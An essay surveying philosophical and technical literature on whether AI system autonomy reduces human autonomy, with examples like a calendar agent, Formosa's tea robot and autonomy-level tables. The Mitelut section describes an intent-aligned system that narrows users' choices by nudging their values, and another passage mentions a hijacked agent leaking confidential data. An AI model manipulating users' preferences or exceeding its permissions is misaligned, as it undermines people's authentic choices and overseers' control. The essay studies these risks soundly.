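# Does autonomy in AI systems itself harm human autonomy, or only the way the systems are designed and used?

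## Human autonomy, system autonomy and the question

The word "autonomy" has two meanings in writing on artificial intelligence. Engineers call an AI system autonomous when it operates without continuous human control, while philosophers call a person autonomous when she directs her life by her own values. As developers build systems that need less supervision, scholars and policymakers have asked whether increasing the autonomy of these systems reduces the autonomy of people.

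Suppose a busy woman lets an AI agent run her calendar and correspondence. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. Hers accepts and declines invitations, moves appointments, answers routine letters and chooses which messages reach her. She chose this arrangement, and it saves her an hour or two a day. In *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, the philosopher Formosa (2021) counts part of this as a loss, because when a machine accepts or refuses an invitation based on its own estimate of the inviter's importance, its user no longer makes a choice that matters. He also argues that delegating less important choices can make a person more autonomous by giving her time for what she values more. But the woman's agent handles both kinds of choice, because invitations to a routine budget meeting and to dinner with an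 estranged brother arrive in the same inbox.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, distinguish local autonomy, which covers particular decisions, from global autonomy, which covers the course of a life. In their example, Ali runs most of her life as she pleases, but her employer keeps assigning her to projects she dislikes, so she has global autonomy but lacks local autonomy at work. The woman with the calendar agent may likewise have given up some say over her Tuesday while keeping or gaining say over her life. A person can also have local autonomy but lack global autonomy, like Bari in the same chapter, who has wide latitude in how she carries out strict family duties but no say over the duties themselves. An agent that let its user choose freely among time slots, after other people's priorities had filled the week, would put that user in a similar position.

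### What an autonomous person has

The philosopher Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, defines human autonomy as a person's effective capacity to act on beliefs, values, motivations and reasons that are in some relevant sense her own. This requires both authenticity and human agency. Authenticity means that her beliefs and values are hers and not the product of manipulation or distortion. Human agency means that she can make and carry out choices that matter, for which she needs certain freedoms and real options. A person can have one without the other. Joseph Raz's man in the pit, an example Formosa borrows, may hold whatever convictions he likes, but he lacks agency because he can make only trivial choices, such as when to eat or sleep. Someone with money and free time whose desires were planted by an advertiser has agency but lacks authenticity.

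Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides the ways AI systems could damage human autonomy into threats to authenticity and threats to agency. Manipulation and deception threaten authenticity, as does adaptive preference formation, in which a person comes to want whatever is on offer. Threats to agency include losing opportunities or basic liberties, being overridden by a system for one's own good, and outsourcing so many decisions that one loses the competence to decide. A calendar agent could cause either kind of harm. It might gradually shape what its user thinks is urgent by filtering her mail, and when it declines an invitation, it removes an option she never saw.

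Autonomy also takes skill. Formosa says a person must be able to reflect critically on her values, adopt ends, imagine herself being otherwise, and regard herself as entitled to set her own course. She also needs self-respect, self-esteem, trust that she can do what she sets out to do, and a sense that her ends are worth pursuing. He expects such skills to deteriorate in people who use them less, though he does not measure the effect. If he is right, the answer to the calendar question may change with time. The woman might lose no autonomy in the first month, but by the third year she might no longer trust her own judgement about whom to see.

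Philosophers disagree about what makes a value a person's own. Procedural theorists say it depends on how she adopted the value or how she regards it, whatever its content. In Harry Frankfurt's version, the best known, a person acts autonomously when she acts on a desire that she wants to have. A smoker who wishes she did not crave cigarettes therefore does not smoke autonomously. Substantive theorists restrict the values themselves. On some Kantian views, a person is autonomous only when she acts from an endorsement of the dignity of all rational agents. A standard example is the 1950s housewife whose upbringing has led her sincerely to endorse her husband's control over her. Frankfurt's test gives no reason to deny that she is autonomous, whereas a Kantian can object that the norm she endorses is incompatible with her own dignity. Procedural theorists therefore have trouble explaining how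 oppression undermines autonomy once its victims endorse it. Substantive theorists can explain this, but they struggle to justify their choice of correct values.

Prunkl's definition leaves this dispute open. The dispute makes no difference in many cases involving software, but it does in some. Suppose that after two years the woman endorses, on reflection, whatever week the agent plans for her. John Christman, whose procedural account Rubel and colleagues describe, would ask whether she would feel alienated from her present values if she considered how she came to hold them. Marina Oshana, whom they contrast with him, would ask whether she still regards herself as the primary authority over her own life, which is a modest substantive requirement. Oshana also holds that a person is not autonomous if her relationships or institutions would let others disable her control over how she lives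 if they wished to. This social condition is close to what republican philosophers call freedom from domination.

### What an autonomous system has

System autonomy, a much less demanding notion than human autonomy, is the degree to which an AI system operates without human control or supervision. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers from four leading venues in their field to see what roboticists mean by the word. In 238 of the papers, "autonomous" served only as a label, with no definition stated or implied. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 of those, about three quarters, it included the absence of a human operator while the robot runs. A robot vacuum cleaner meets that standard without needing values or consciousness.

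Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, distinguish the descriptive use of "autonomy" for machines from its normative use for people. The word describes a technical fact about a machine but carries moral weight when applied to a person, and they warn against extending that weight to machines. Formosa draws out one consequence, which is that respecting a person's autonomy requires her consent, while people owe machines no such respect, at least for now. The woman therefore does not wrong her calendar agent by switching it off.

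Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that the term "AI agent" still has no standard definition. OpenAI's definition stresses completing tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent also cite Shome and colleagues (2026), whose participants were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they had to take over. People can evidently give an agent control without knowing how much they have given it.

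How much control a person keeps depends on the arrangement, which is commonly described by her position relative to the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the system offers options and does nothing until she picks one. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself unless she intervenes. With a human out of the loop, she cannot decide what it does. Formosa illustrates all three with a single household robot. It advises its owner on clothes only when she asks, calls the emergency services after a suspected fall unless she stops it within ten seconds, and reports its location to the manufacturer regardless of her wishes. Each function of a machine can therefore have its own loop position. These positions are also only formal. People tend to over-rely on automated advice, which is known as automation bias, and a user who approves every suggestion is in practice no longer in the loop.

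Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) offer a finer scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement, and they name five levels after the role that remains for the user. To isolate that role, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same at every level. The user asks for help researching how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

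| Level and user's role | Controls the user must have | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | She manages the planning; the agent acts only on her call or with her approval | She does the research; the agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and completes her code |
| 2. Collaborator | Control can pass in either direction; both work from a shared record of progress | They edit a plan together; the agent reads reports, and she keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis |
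| 3. Consultant | Channels for detailed feedback, beyond simple approval | The agent does most of the work and asks which literature to pursue; she can pause it and request changes but cannot take over |
| 4. Approver | Approval of consequential actions, on conditions that she can set | The agent shows its plan without inviting comment and returns to her for passwords and a final yes on the format |
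| 5. Observer | An emergency off switch | The agent produces the whole report alone; she can read its activity logs |

Because only the user's role changes from row to row, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separable from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task. They also separate autonomy from the range of tools an agent has. An agent that can only call a calculator may do sums all day without supervision, while another with many tools stops repeatedly for feedback. If they are right, better models do not by themselves reduce people's control, because someone chooses how much autonomy a system has.

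The separation is less clean in their proposed test for measuring autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds user involvement in stages until the agent reaches a set level of accuracy. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. An unreliable agent that its maker ships with no approval step would therefore score low on autonomy, although nobody supervises it. The test seems to measure how much autonomy an agent can have without failing, which is useful to know but different from how much autonomy its designers gave it.

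A second limit matters more for human autonomy. The levels cover only the user, meaning whoever issues the request, which on Feng and colleagues' definition can be another AI system. They leave out other people the system affects. When a calendar agent turns down a stranger who wants a meeting, the stranger has no more say at level 1 than at level 5.

### Why the two are not one quantity

The word "autonomy" means different things for machines and people. A machine's autonomy is freedom from supervision in some task, while a person's is the capacity to act on her own values. Either can change without the other, contrary to the common picture Formosa describes, in which the two form a zero-sum game and each decision a person offloads subtracts from her autonomy and adds to the machine's. Someone who runs a robot vacuum cleaner in an empty flat lets a machine work unsupervised without making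 anyone less able to live by their values. A man loses some autonomy when his business partner deceives him, but no machine gains any.

Even involvement in a task, which is a narrower concept than autonomy, is not a fixed total divided between human and robot. Kim and colleagues rate human and robot involvement separately, and criticise models in which 90% human involvement implies 10% robot involvement. A remotely operated robot relies on its operator for nearly everything and contributes almost nothing towards a goal itself. A drone swarm typically has high involvement from both humans and robots.

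Formosa's own counterexample is Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around by herself and would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. If she had to steer a robot across the room by remote control, she would have more control over the robot but less time to read. A robot that navigates by itself lets her keep reading. In this case, more system autonomy brings more human autonomy, because Sally does not value steering the robot.

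System autonomy and human autonomy are different things, but they can still be related, as height and weight are. By definition, the more autonomous a system is, the less control humans have over its operation. The disagreement is about what this control is worth to the person who gives it up. Anyone who thinks that control over a task is always part of a person's capacity to act on her own values, and that nothing she gets in return can make up for losing it, can argue that system autonomy trades off against human autonomy. That argument is not open to someone who thinks that steering a tea robot contributes nothing to this capacity.

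### Three claims

The debate mixes three claims that need different kinds of support. The strongest, the inherent trade-off, is that more system autonomy necessarily means less human autonomy, however the systems are designed and used. One counterexample would refute it, and Sally's case looks like one unless a defender can show that she lost more autonomy than she gained.

Sally's case is consistent with the tendency claim, which says that more system autonomy usually, but not always, lowers human autonomy. Because this is a claim about frequency, it needs evidence about how people fare with real systems. Even if the claim is true, system autonomy may not be the cause. For instance, firms that build highly autonomous products might also be the firms that provide too few ways to intervene. High system autonomy would then be a sign of likely harm, but the lack of ways to intervene would cause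 it.

The third claim is that harm to human autonomy depends wholly on deployment context, meaning the purpose, setting, permissions, safeguards and institutions within which people use a system. This implies that two very different systems would do the same harm, or none, in the same context. Refuting the inherent trade-off is not enough to establish this claim. Prunkl argues against such a trade-off but accepts that autonomous systems can damage human autonomy, and her list of the main sources of risk includes the unpredictability of some systems, which is hard to describe as a feature of their context.

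The word "context" causes some of the confusion because it often covers everything except autonomy, including the system's design. Design and deployment need separate treatment because different people control them. The developer of the calendar agent determines whether it has an approval step and how reliably it summarises a letter. The woman or her employer decides which accounts it may open, whether the approval step stays on, and whether anybody reads the logs. Suppose the agent declines the brother's dinner and she never finds out. The fault lies in the design if the developer provided no way to flag doubtful cases, and in the deployment if her employer turned the flags off to save time.

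The level of autonomy can be a matter of design or of use. Feng and colleagues treat it as the developer's decision, but at level 4 they let the user set the conditions for approval. They also propose certificates that would state the maximum level at which an agent may operate. These would have to be renewed whenever the agent's tools or environment change, since either change can alter how it interacts with people. So if an agent harms people in one office but not in another, an investigator can justifiably blame the deployment only after checking that both offices were running the same system.

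## The view that machine autonomy reduces human autonomy

The worry that people lose autonomy as machines gain it is much older than today's AI agents. Prunkl cites a 1997 paper on self-driving vehicles, *A hybrid human-computer autonomous vehicle architecture*, in which Bayouth, Nourbakhsh and Thorpe spoke of a potential "transfer" of human autonomy to autonomous systems. The worry assumes that autonomy is like money, which the giver loses when the receiver gains it, rather than like knowledge, which a teacher still has after sharing it.

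Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, express the worry more cautiously, warning that growth in artificial autonomy "may undermine the flourishing of human autonomy". They observe that people who adopt AI willingly cede some of their power to decide, so respecting autonomy means striking a balance between the decision-making power that people keep and the power that they delegate. Of the six sets of ethical principles for AI that they compared, four mention autonomy explicitly.

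This claim is about human autonomy itself rather than safety in general, but it is weak. The word "may" doesn't commit Floridi and Cowls even to the tendency claim, let alone to an inherent trade-off. One of the six documents they analyze, the Montreal Declaration, calls for the development of AI to promote the autonomy of all human beings. If the trade-off were inherent, only AI with very little autonomy could meet that request. Still, a defender of the inherent trade-off can build on Floridi and Cowls's description of delegation, even where efficacy justifies it, as a "loss of control over decision-making", and on the image of a balance, which suggests that any autonomy machines gain is taken from humans.

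### The fixed-stock argument

Put in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Either a person or a system makes each significant decision in that person's life.
2. Making significant decisions is part of being autonomous, so a person who makes fewer of them is less autonomous.
3. The stock of significant decisions is fixed, so handing one to a system does not give the person another to make. (This is the fixed-stock premise.)
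4. As systems become more autonomous, they make more of these decisions.

It follows that more system autonomy means less human autonomy. If the woman with the calendar agent faces fifty significant decisions in a year and the agent takes ten, she makes forty. Each handover is a net loss because the argument assumes a fixed stock of decisions. Without that premise, the hours she saves might lead to twelve new decisions, such as whether to retrain as a nurse or take in a lodger, and she would make fifty-two. Formosa's tea-robot case relies on a gain of this kind.

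The other premises also need revision. People and systems often share decisions, as when a user and an agent edit a plan together. A defender can reply that either the person or the system still makes the final decision. But then a system that always leaves the final decision to its user does not reduce her autonomy, and the argument applies only to systems that can act without her approval. And some autonomous systems, such as robot vacuum cleaners, make no significant decisions. So the argument shows at most that system autonomy reduces human autonomy when systems take over significant decisions.

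Within that range, the premise that the stock of decisions is fixed is more plausible than it first looks. A court hears a certain number of cases a year, and if software passes sentence in a third of them, judges pass sentence in only two thirds. The time this saves won't, or at least shouldn't, produce more defendants for judges to sentence. Some private decisions are also hard to replace. If the agent declines dinner with the woman's estranged brother, getting to decide about a lodger doesn't make up for it, because she cared about the decision over dinner, not about how many decisions she makes in a year.

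The range of tasks a system can handle also matters. A washing machine frees an hour for things that washing machines can't do. A general-purpose agent can also help with the new decisions that arise in the freed hour, for example by comparing nursing courses or vetting lodgers. Users can decline its help, and some will. But if most accept it most of the time, they will make fewer decisions themselves even though there are more to make. That would support the tendency claim but not an inherent trade-off, because the result depends on what people choose to do with the agent.

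### Why people might keep handing decisions over

Chiodo (2021), in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, sees humans and machines changing places. "Autonomy" combines the Greek for "self" with *nomos*, law, while "automation" comes from a verb that means to act offhand or at random. For Kant, autonomy is the will's property of being a law to itself, and it makes a person free, moral and therefore open to blame. People now call vehicles, weapons and software autonomous, and she argues that they increasingly behave like automata themselves, passing on the output of a process instead of answering for a decision. In her view, they do this to escape responsibility, using the machine as a scapegoat.

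Most of Chiodo's examples are small and come from her own experience. Google displayed the wrong university beside her name, and each time she submitted proof of the right one, she received the same refusal from a no-reply address. She eventually traced the error to a former publisher's website and had it corrected by talking to a person there. At her own university, software for assessing research treated articles in a recognised arts and humanities index as if they were not indexed, because its makers had trained it on scientific and technical work. Chiodo sat on the committee that kept using it. She thinks her colleagues wanted to save time, but also to be able to blame the system for any mistakes.

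Chiodo finds the same pattern in a 2017 safety report from Waymo, the self-driving car company. In Waymo's internal tests of partly automated cars, drivers trusted the technology too much and did not watch the road closely enough to take over safely. Waymo responded by developing fully self-driving cars, "allowing passengers to stay passengers". Chiodo objects that when people failed to carry their share of responsibility, the company relieved them of all of it. But Waymo gave a safety reason, that a sudden handover is dangerous, and drivers who stop watching a dull road may simply be bored, so her theory about motives fits this case less well than it fits the university committee.

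Even where Chiodo's account fits, machine autonomy is not the main cause of the loss of human autonomy. In her account, people want to avoid blame, and autonomous systems give them a convenient way to do it. A manager can do something similar without software by blaming head office. Her evidence consists of a few anecdotes, and she hedges nearly every step with "seem" or "may", so she is best read as proposing a tendency. The harm she describes is to human autonomy, which she calls the core of human identity in Western culture.

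The Google case is a bigger problem for the view that autonomy passes from the user to the machine. The people who avoided responsibility worked at Google or had built its correction process, while Chiodo, who had delegated nothing, lost a say in how the world saw her. Counting the decisions that a user hands over would therefore miss her loss.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Recent papers on AI agents reach a firmer conclusion, though mostly for other reasons. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the more control people cede to an agent, the more risks they face. They rank agents by how much the underlying model controls what the program does, whereas Feng and colleagues rank them by the role left to the user. For each level, Mitchell and colleagues describe the effects on several values, including helpfulness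 and safety.

| Level | What the model determines | Help it can give | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Automates repetitive tasks under direct supervision | Clear boundaries and full human oversight |
| Router | Which preset path the program takes | Sends tasks to suitable tools | Limited, contained risks |
| Tool call | How the program carries out its functions | Handles complex uses of tools | Tools may combine in unexpected, harmful ways |
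| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and whether to continue | Manages entire workflows | Complex risks that nobody can predict or prevent |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Automates complex processes completely | No limit on potentially harmful actions |

Much of the rising risk comes from the accumulation of errors and the loss of barriers. A person can check a false statement from a simple processor, but in a multi-step agent the false statement can lead to a wrong choice of tool, and every later step then builds on that mistake. Up to the level of the multi-step agent, developers control the code that an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may open a breach that they didn't foresee. A criminal who hijacks such an agent can extract confidential information and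 use that information to find more victims.

Mitchell and colleagues based this analysis on research, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted the benefits and harms they found under fourteen values and reasoned about how each would change with the level of autonomy. They did not count accidents at each level, so their central claim depends on how plausible the mechanisms are. The claim is also broader than their findings. In their summary, risk grows with autonomy for seven values, including accuracy, privacy and security, but for another five, including efficiency and equity, benefits may grow too.

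Human autonomy is not one of the fourteen. The closest is "assistiveness", which they explain in an appendix as supporting human agency, and they expect both its benefits and its risks to increase with an agent's autonomy. One of their examples is an agent that helps a blind person find the way through busy staircases. More autonomy in such an agent could give its user more freedom. They claim that risk tends to rise with autonomy, and they worry most about the risk to people's safety.

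Their historical example has the same focus. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their posts before people compared different warning systems and recognised a false alarm. This is an excellent reason to keep people involved in decisions about nuclear war, because millions might otherwise have died. The reason would be just as good if the officers' own autonomy had no value.

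Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, come closer to the inherent trade-off, but only in a few sentences. They adopt three levels of autonomy from a 1990 model, in which a system achieves objectives that someone has set, adapts to changes in its environment, or develops its own objectives. Most of their twelve arguments concern other dangers, such as existential threat, bias, deception, security and job losses. They also point to the OECD's count of AI incidents in the news, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then, from February 2023, climbed steeply to more than 600. That rise followed the launch of ChatGPT, when the use of AI and press interest in it were growing fast. The count does not separate autonomous systems from others, so it provides little evidence about autonomy.

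Adewumi and colleagues write that removing people from the loop eliminates human autonomy completely, and that autonomous AI reduces it even when the AI is below the highest level of autonomy. Taken literally, this means that machine autonomy inherently comes at the expense of human autonomy, but they don't argue for that claim at any length. Elsewhere they recommend keeping a human in the loop to promote the autonomy of both humans and AI, which would be impossible if one could grow only by reducing the other. They also cite the same earlier work, by Fernández Llorca and Gómez, first for a decline in people's *sense* of agency and later for a loss of agency and autonomy. These are different, since a passenger may feel helpless in a car that is taking her where she chose to go.

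### Losing control to a system that does what people want

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew's argument in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) centers on the opposite error, feeling in control without being so. Much safety research aims to build intent-aligned systems, which try to do what people want. Mitelut and colleagues argue that even a truthful system that understood its users perfectly and sought no power for itself would gradually leave people with less control over their future.

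The argument starts from the fact that human intentions have causes, including upbringing, politics and, increasingly, AI systems. Suppose a system is judged by how much people approve of its actions. It can earn approval by solving their problems, or it can make them easier to please by narrowing what they want or making their choices more predictable. When the problems are hard, changing the people may be easier, so an optimiser could end up manipulating them even if nobody designed it to.

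People also might not notice. According to one leading theory, the brain produces a sense of agency by comparing an action's predicted and observed outcomes. This comparison is a good way to tell whether you or somebody else moved your arm, but it doesn't help you find out whether somebody else shaped your goal in moving it.

To make the idea precise, Mitelut and colleagues represent a person's agency as the total value of the goals open to her:

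F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ)

Here each g is a goal that would promote her well-being, and f rates it by its value to her and her ability to achieve it. An intent-aligned system selects the action with the highest predicted rating from her, given what she intends, without using f. Mitelut and colleagues would add a separate term for how the action changes the future goals of everyone it affects, with a penalty whenever it makes a goal less valuable or harder to reach. The penalty prevents a large gain in one goal, such as a brilliant career, from offsetting the complete loss of another, such as keeping her friends, as it could in a plain sum.

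They illustrate the problem with simulations of a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions. In the simplest simulation, the actions pay 1, 4, 10 and 100, with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%. Each is worth 1 on average, so the person picks at random. An AI system watches and updates its estimate of each action's value after every result. Over ten runs of 10,000 steps, it ranked the four actions best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, although the person had no preference. The system knew the true rewards. Luck alone produced the bias, because an action with rare payoffs looks better than it is after a win and worse than it is after a long losing streak.

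At this stage the bias affects nobody because the system only watches. In the next simulation, random outside influences shift how much the person values each action, without any AI involvement, and she still chooses all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then add a system that recommends whichever action it rates highest and slightly raises that action's value to the person. Each nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet she ends up choosing a single action nearly all the time. Letting the system see only her original values slows this narrowing but does not stop it.

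Even a nudge this weak can matter if it is repeated in the same direction. As a rough calculation, ten thousand random pushes of size 1, up or down, mostly cancel out and typically leave a value about 100 from where it started, while ten thousand nudges of 1/200 in the same direction add up to 50. The system also favours whatever is already ahead, so an early lead tends to grow.

The result depends heavily on the simulations' assumptions. The simulated person's values shift whenever the system nudges them, and she never gets bored, grows suspicious or asks a friend. All four actions are equally good, so neglecting three of them gives her no reason to return to them. Most importantly, the modellers built the influence in, whereas the larger argument most needs evidence that a system would learn for itself that changing people is easier than helping them. The simulations do show that a small,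 steady bias can narrow a person's choices even when the system is honest and has accurate information about her values. That is a real concern about recommendation software, but it is far from showing that every intent-aligned system will deplete human agency.

Mitelut and colleagues do make that stronger claim in places, calling the outcome necessary, though elsewhere they call it likely. They fear that humans will lose autonomy, both in agency, because options disappear, and perhaps also in authenticity, because a system's influence changes what people value. They also connect this loss with human extinction, but the argument does not depend on that.

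However, Mitelut and colleagues are probably not describing a harm of system autonomy. The simulated system only gives advice and the person makes every choice, so it would usually be classified as having a human in the loop throughout. If people can lose autonomy to an adviser, then making the final decision does not always protect them, and approval steps may not solve the problem. But a system would also need hardly any autonomy to do this kind of damage. And since Mitelut and colleagues believe that a different objective would prevent the loss, they attribute it to how developers design the system.

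### Proposals to limit machine autonomy

Floridi and Cowls conclude that people should restrict the autonomy of machines and make it intrinsically reversible, as when a pilot can switch off the autopilot. They also want people to choose which decisions to delegate. Chiodo asks only that people reflect on what they are trading away.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They would permit semi-autonomous ones, with reliable override systems and new methods of checking that agents stay within their limits, and they would apply the same rule to artificial general intelligence if anyone builds it. They define full autonomy in two ways, which affects how much the ban covers. In their table of levels, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code. In the text, they add that it does so "beyond predefined constraints". A programming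 assistant that tests its own scripts inside a sealed environment would be banned under the first definition but not the second.

The title of Adewumi and colleagues' paper suggests a similar ban, but they define a fully autonomous system as one that sets its own objectives *without responsible human oversight*. Their rule therefore requires oversight but doesn't limit autonomy, so even a system that sets its own objectives could be acceptable under supervision. They recommend that developers and other stakeholders decide what oversight means in each case, which gives developers considerable say in how they are overseen. Mitelut and colleagues would instead change what systems optimise. Because nobody can calculate how an action affects every person's future options, they suggest starting with checks against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They concede that even this could slow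 the development of AI.

None of these proposals goes as far as the fixed-stock argument requires. If people lose autonomy whenever a significant decision passes to a machine, they start losing it long before an agent can write its own code, so banning the highest level of autonomy would not prevent most of the losses. Human oversight would help only if the overseer returned the decision to the person whose life it affected. Reversibility would protect only future decisions. After missing dinner with her brother, the woman could switch off her calendar agent and answer next month's invitations herself, but she could not take back the decision it had made about that dinner.

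## The view that harm comes from design and use

Prunkl argues that machine autonomy does not itself harm human autonomy. If she is right, limiting machine autonomy would not protect people. She divides human autonomy into authenticity and agency, and asks whether either depends on how independent a system is from human control.

### Prunkl's argument

AI systems can undermine a person's authenticity by showing her manipulative content tailored to her, which distorts her beliefs and values. They can also support authenticity, for example by helping someone think through a complicated decision or helping a doctor overcome a bias in his clinical judgement. Prunkl attributes the difference to how developers design a system and how and where people use it, so she finds no inherent trade-off between system autonomy and authenticity.

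A lender might run a chatbot to talk people into loans, while a charity runs one to help them work out whether they can afford to borrow. If both chatbots operate without supervision, autonomy cannot explain why only the lender's chatbot manipulates people. Autonomy may still affect how much harm that chatbot does. If an employee had to approve every message, it might reach fifty people a day instead of fifty thousand.

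On agency, Prunkl first argues that voluntarily delegating a task does not mean giving up autonomy, using the example of a woman who asks a friend to do her shopping. She then argues that what matters is whether a system restricts the freedoms and opportunities that a society considers fundamental, for example by coercing people. Whether the system acts autonomously in doing so is "secondary". One of her examples is software that decides loan applications. A refused applicant may have to give up on a house or a business, and would be no better off if a clerk had applied the same scoring rule by hand.

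Prunkl concludes that autonomous systems can harm human autonomy, but "do not do so in virtue of their 'autonomy'". She attributes the risks primarily to how people use the systems, to the context and to the unpredictability of some systems. Besides the loan software, she mentions recommendation algorithms that keep people on social media for longer than they would approve of on reflection.

This goes further than denying an inherent trade-off. A dropped vase breaks because it is brittle, not because it is blue, since a brittle green vase would break too. Applying the same test to the loan software means changing its autonomy and keeping everything else the same. The case of the pencil-and-paper clerk supports Prunkl's view, since the applicant loses the loan either way. But suppose someone left a zero off the applicant's income. An officer who had to sign every refusal might have noticed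 that a surgeon was unlikely to earn £9,000 a year. If nobody checks, the refusal stands. The scoring rule is the same in both cases and only the supervision differs, so the applicant loses her loan partly because the system is autonomous.

Prunkl could reply that the bank deployed the software badly, because someone should have reviewed refusals. That is true, but less supervision means more system autonomy by definition, so a missing review is both a fault in deployment and an increase in autonomy. If every missing check counts only as bad deployment, no harm could count against autonomy, and Prunkl's claim becomes true whatever the evidence. The claim is more defensible if it is about autonomy taken alone. Knowing that a system runs unsupervised is not enough to tell whether it will damage human autonomy, because that also depends on what the system does, to whom and in what setting.

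Sahlgren and Laitinen reach a similar view in *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?* by listing eight ways to violate a person's autonomy, including blocking her path, manipulating her, deciding what is best for her and assigning her a gender she does not identify with. Like a fallen tree, a delivery robot that blocks the pavement has no duties, but its designers ought to build it to let people pass. They derive a similar requirement from each of the other violations. They trace most conflicts between AI and human autonomy to "contingent design features", such as a lack of transparency, and infer that there is no intrinsic or necessary tension between the two.

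That inference is too quick, because "most" leaves room for some conflicts with other causes. One of their eight violations is willing deference, in which a person relies on a machine instead of forming her own judgement, and they want designers to build systems that discourage it. But people use a calendar agent so that they can rely on it, and discouraging this would work against its purpose. Jain (2024), in *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem*, gives another difficult example, software that estimates a defendant's risk for a court. Judges may feel pressure to follow the estimate, and defendants are judged partly on what people with similar profiles have done. Better design might relieve the pressure on judges, but it could not stop the software from using other people's behaviour, because that is how it estimates risk. This harm to defendants is not due to the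 system's autonomy, since a court could do the same with a paper checklist, but it is not a flaw that better design could fix either.

### Sally, Sam and Corti

Formosa agrees that the effect on human autonomy depends on design, regulation and use, but he argues from cases. In the tea-robot case, Sally decides when she wants tea, and the robot decides how to cross the room without spilling it or treading on the cat. She therefore controls the decision she cares about and leaves the others to the robot.

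Sam, a businessman, lets his robot choose some of his goals as well as the means to them, unlike Sally. The robot looks at his schedule, picks a shirt and tie for the morning's meeting and brings them when he needs to get dressed. It also orders a taxi that will get him there five minutes early, as he likes. Sam uses the time he saves to read documents for the meeting. Formosa still counts this arrangement as a gain in autonomy, because Sam thinks reading the documents matters more than choosing a tie.

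The same robot could make another man less autonomous. If he wears his late father's ties to difficult meetings and chooses among them with care, a robot that picks one for him takes away a choice that matters to him. The robot's design and settings are the same for both men, but their values differ. A better-designed robot might ask its owner about his ties first, which supports Formosa's view, but the designer would have to know that ties were worth asking about.

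Formosa's third case is Corti, a machine that analyses callers' breathing and speech during emergency calls and tells the operator whether a caller is at risk of a heart attack. The operator decides what to do with this advice. If the emergency service let Corti decide whether to send an ambulance, with no way for the operator to intervene, the operator would lose an important decision to Corti. This looks like the zero-sum trade-off between machine and human autonomy that Formosa rejects as a general account.

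The comparison leaves out the caller. An autonomous Corti that sent ambulances sooner would take one decision away from the operator, but it might save people who would then make their own choices for decades. If it wrongly refused to send one, a caller could lose all her future choices. Neither the operator's loss nor the caller's gain is enough to show how greater system autonomy affects human autonomy overall.

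Formosa also describes robots that would take over much bigger decisions. One uses a dating app on its owner's behalf and decides whom she will date. Another chooses her child's school from data on school performance and the child's learning preferences. Formosa thinks the owner loses some autonomy even if she agreed to the arrangement and the robot chooses well, because she has less control over important parts of her life.

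His examples fill all four combinations of high or low system autonomy with gain or loss of human autonomy:

| | People gain autonomy | People lose autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **High system autonomy** | A robot crosses the room by itself to bring Sally's tea while she reads | A robot decides whom its owner dates or where her child goes to school |
| **Low system autonomy** | Corti warns an operator that a caller may be at risk of a heart attack, and the operator decides what to do | A voice assistant that speaks only when addressed answers a sexist insult submissively |

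The voice assistant is based on Apple's Siri, which at one point responded to such an insult with "I'd blush if I could". Formosa argues that submissive assistants with female personas can reinforce norms that damage women's autonomy. A remote-controlled tea robot also has low autonomy, but Sally is better off with it than with no robot, because she can at least get a cup of tea. She is worse off only compared with someone whose robot steers itself, since she has to steer hers when she would rather be reading.

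### Necessity and tendency

Sally has more autonomy with the tea robot that steers itself than with the other one, so greater system autonomy does not necessarily reduce human autonomy. The table also shows that a system can harm human autonomy without being highly autonomous itself, as the voice assistant can.

None of this refutes the tendency claim. Smoking is neither sufficient nor necessary for lung cancer, since most smokers never develop it and some people who have never smoked do, but it is still a major cause. All four combinations of smoking status and cancer occur, and the evidence for a tendency comes from how many people fall into each.

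Suppose that out of 100 highly autonomous AI systems, 80 reduce people's autonomy and 20, including Sally's robot, increase it. Out of 100 less autonomous systems, 30 reduce it and 70 increase it. There would be plenty of examples of all four combinations, yet the highly autonomous systems would be more than twice as likely to reduce people's autonomy. These numbers are invented, and neither Prunkl nor Formosa offers real ones.

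Collecting more examples does not solve this problem. Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, found that AI can help or harm a person's understanding, her competence to decide and the voluntariness of her choices. It can explain information or fabricate it, and reveal options or remove them, as when residents must accept a scheduling system's objectionable conditions to receive public benefits. Hofmann searched Google Scholar for such examples and stopped when they began to repeat. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of effect AI can have, but it cannot show which are common.

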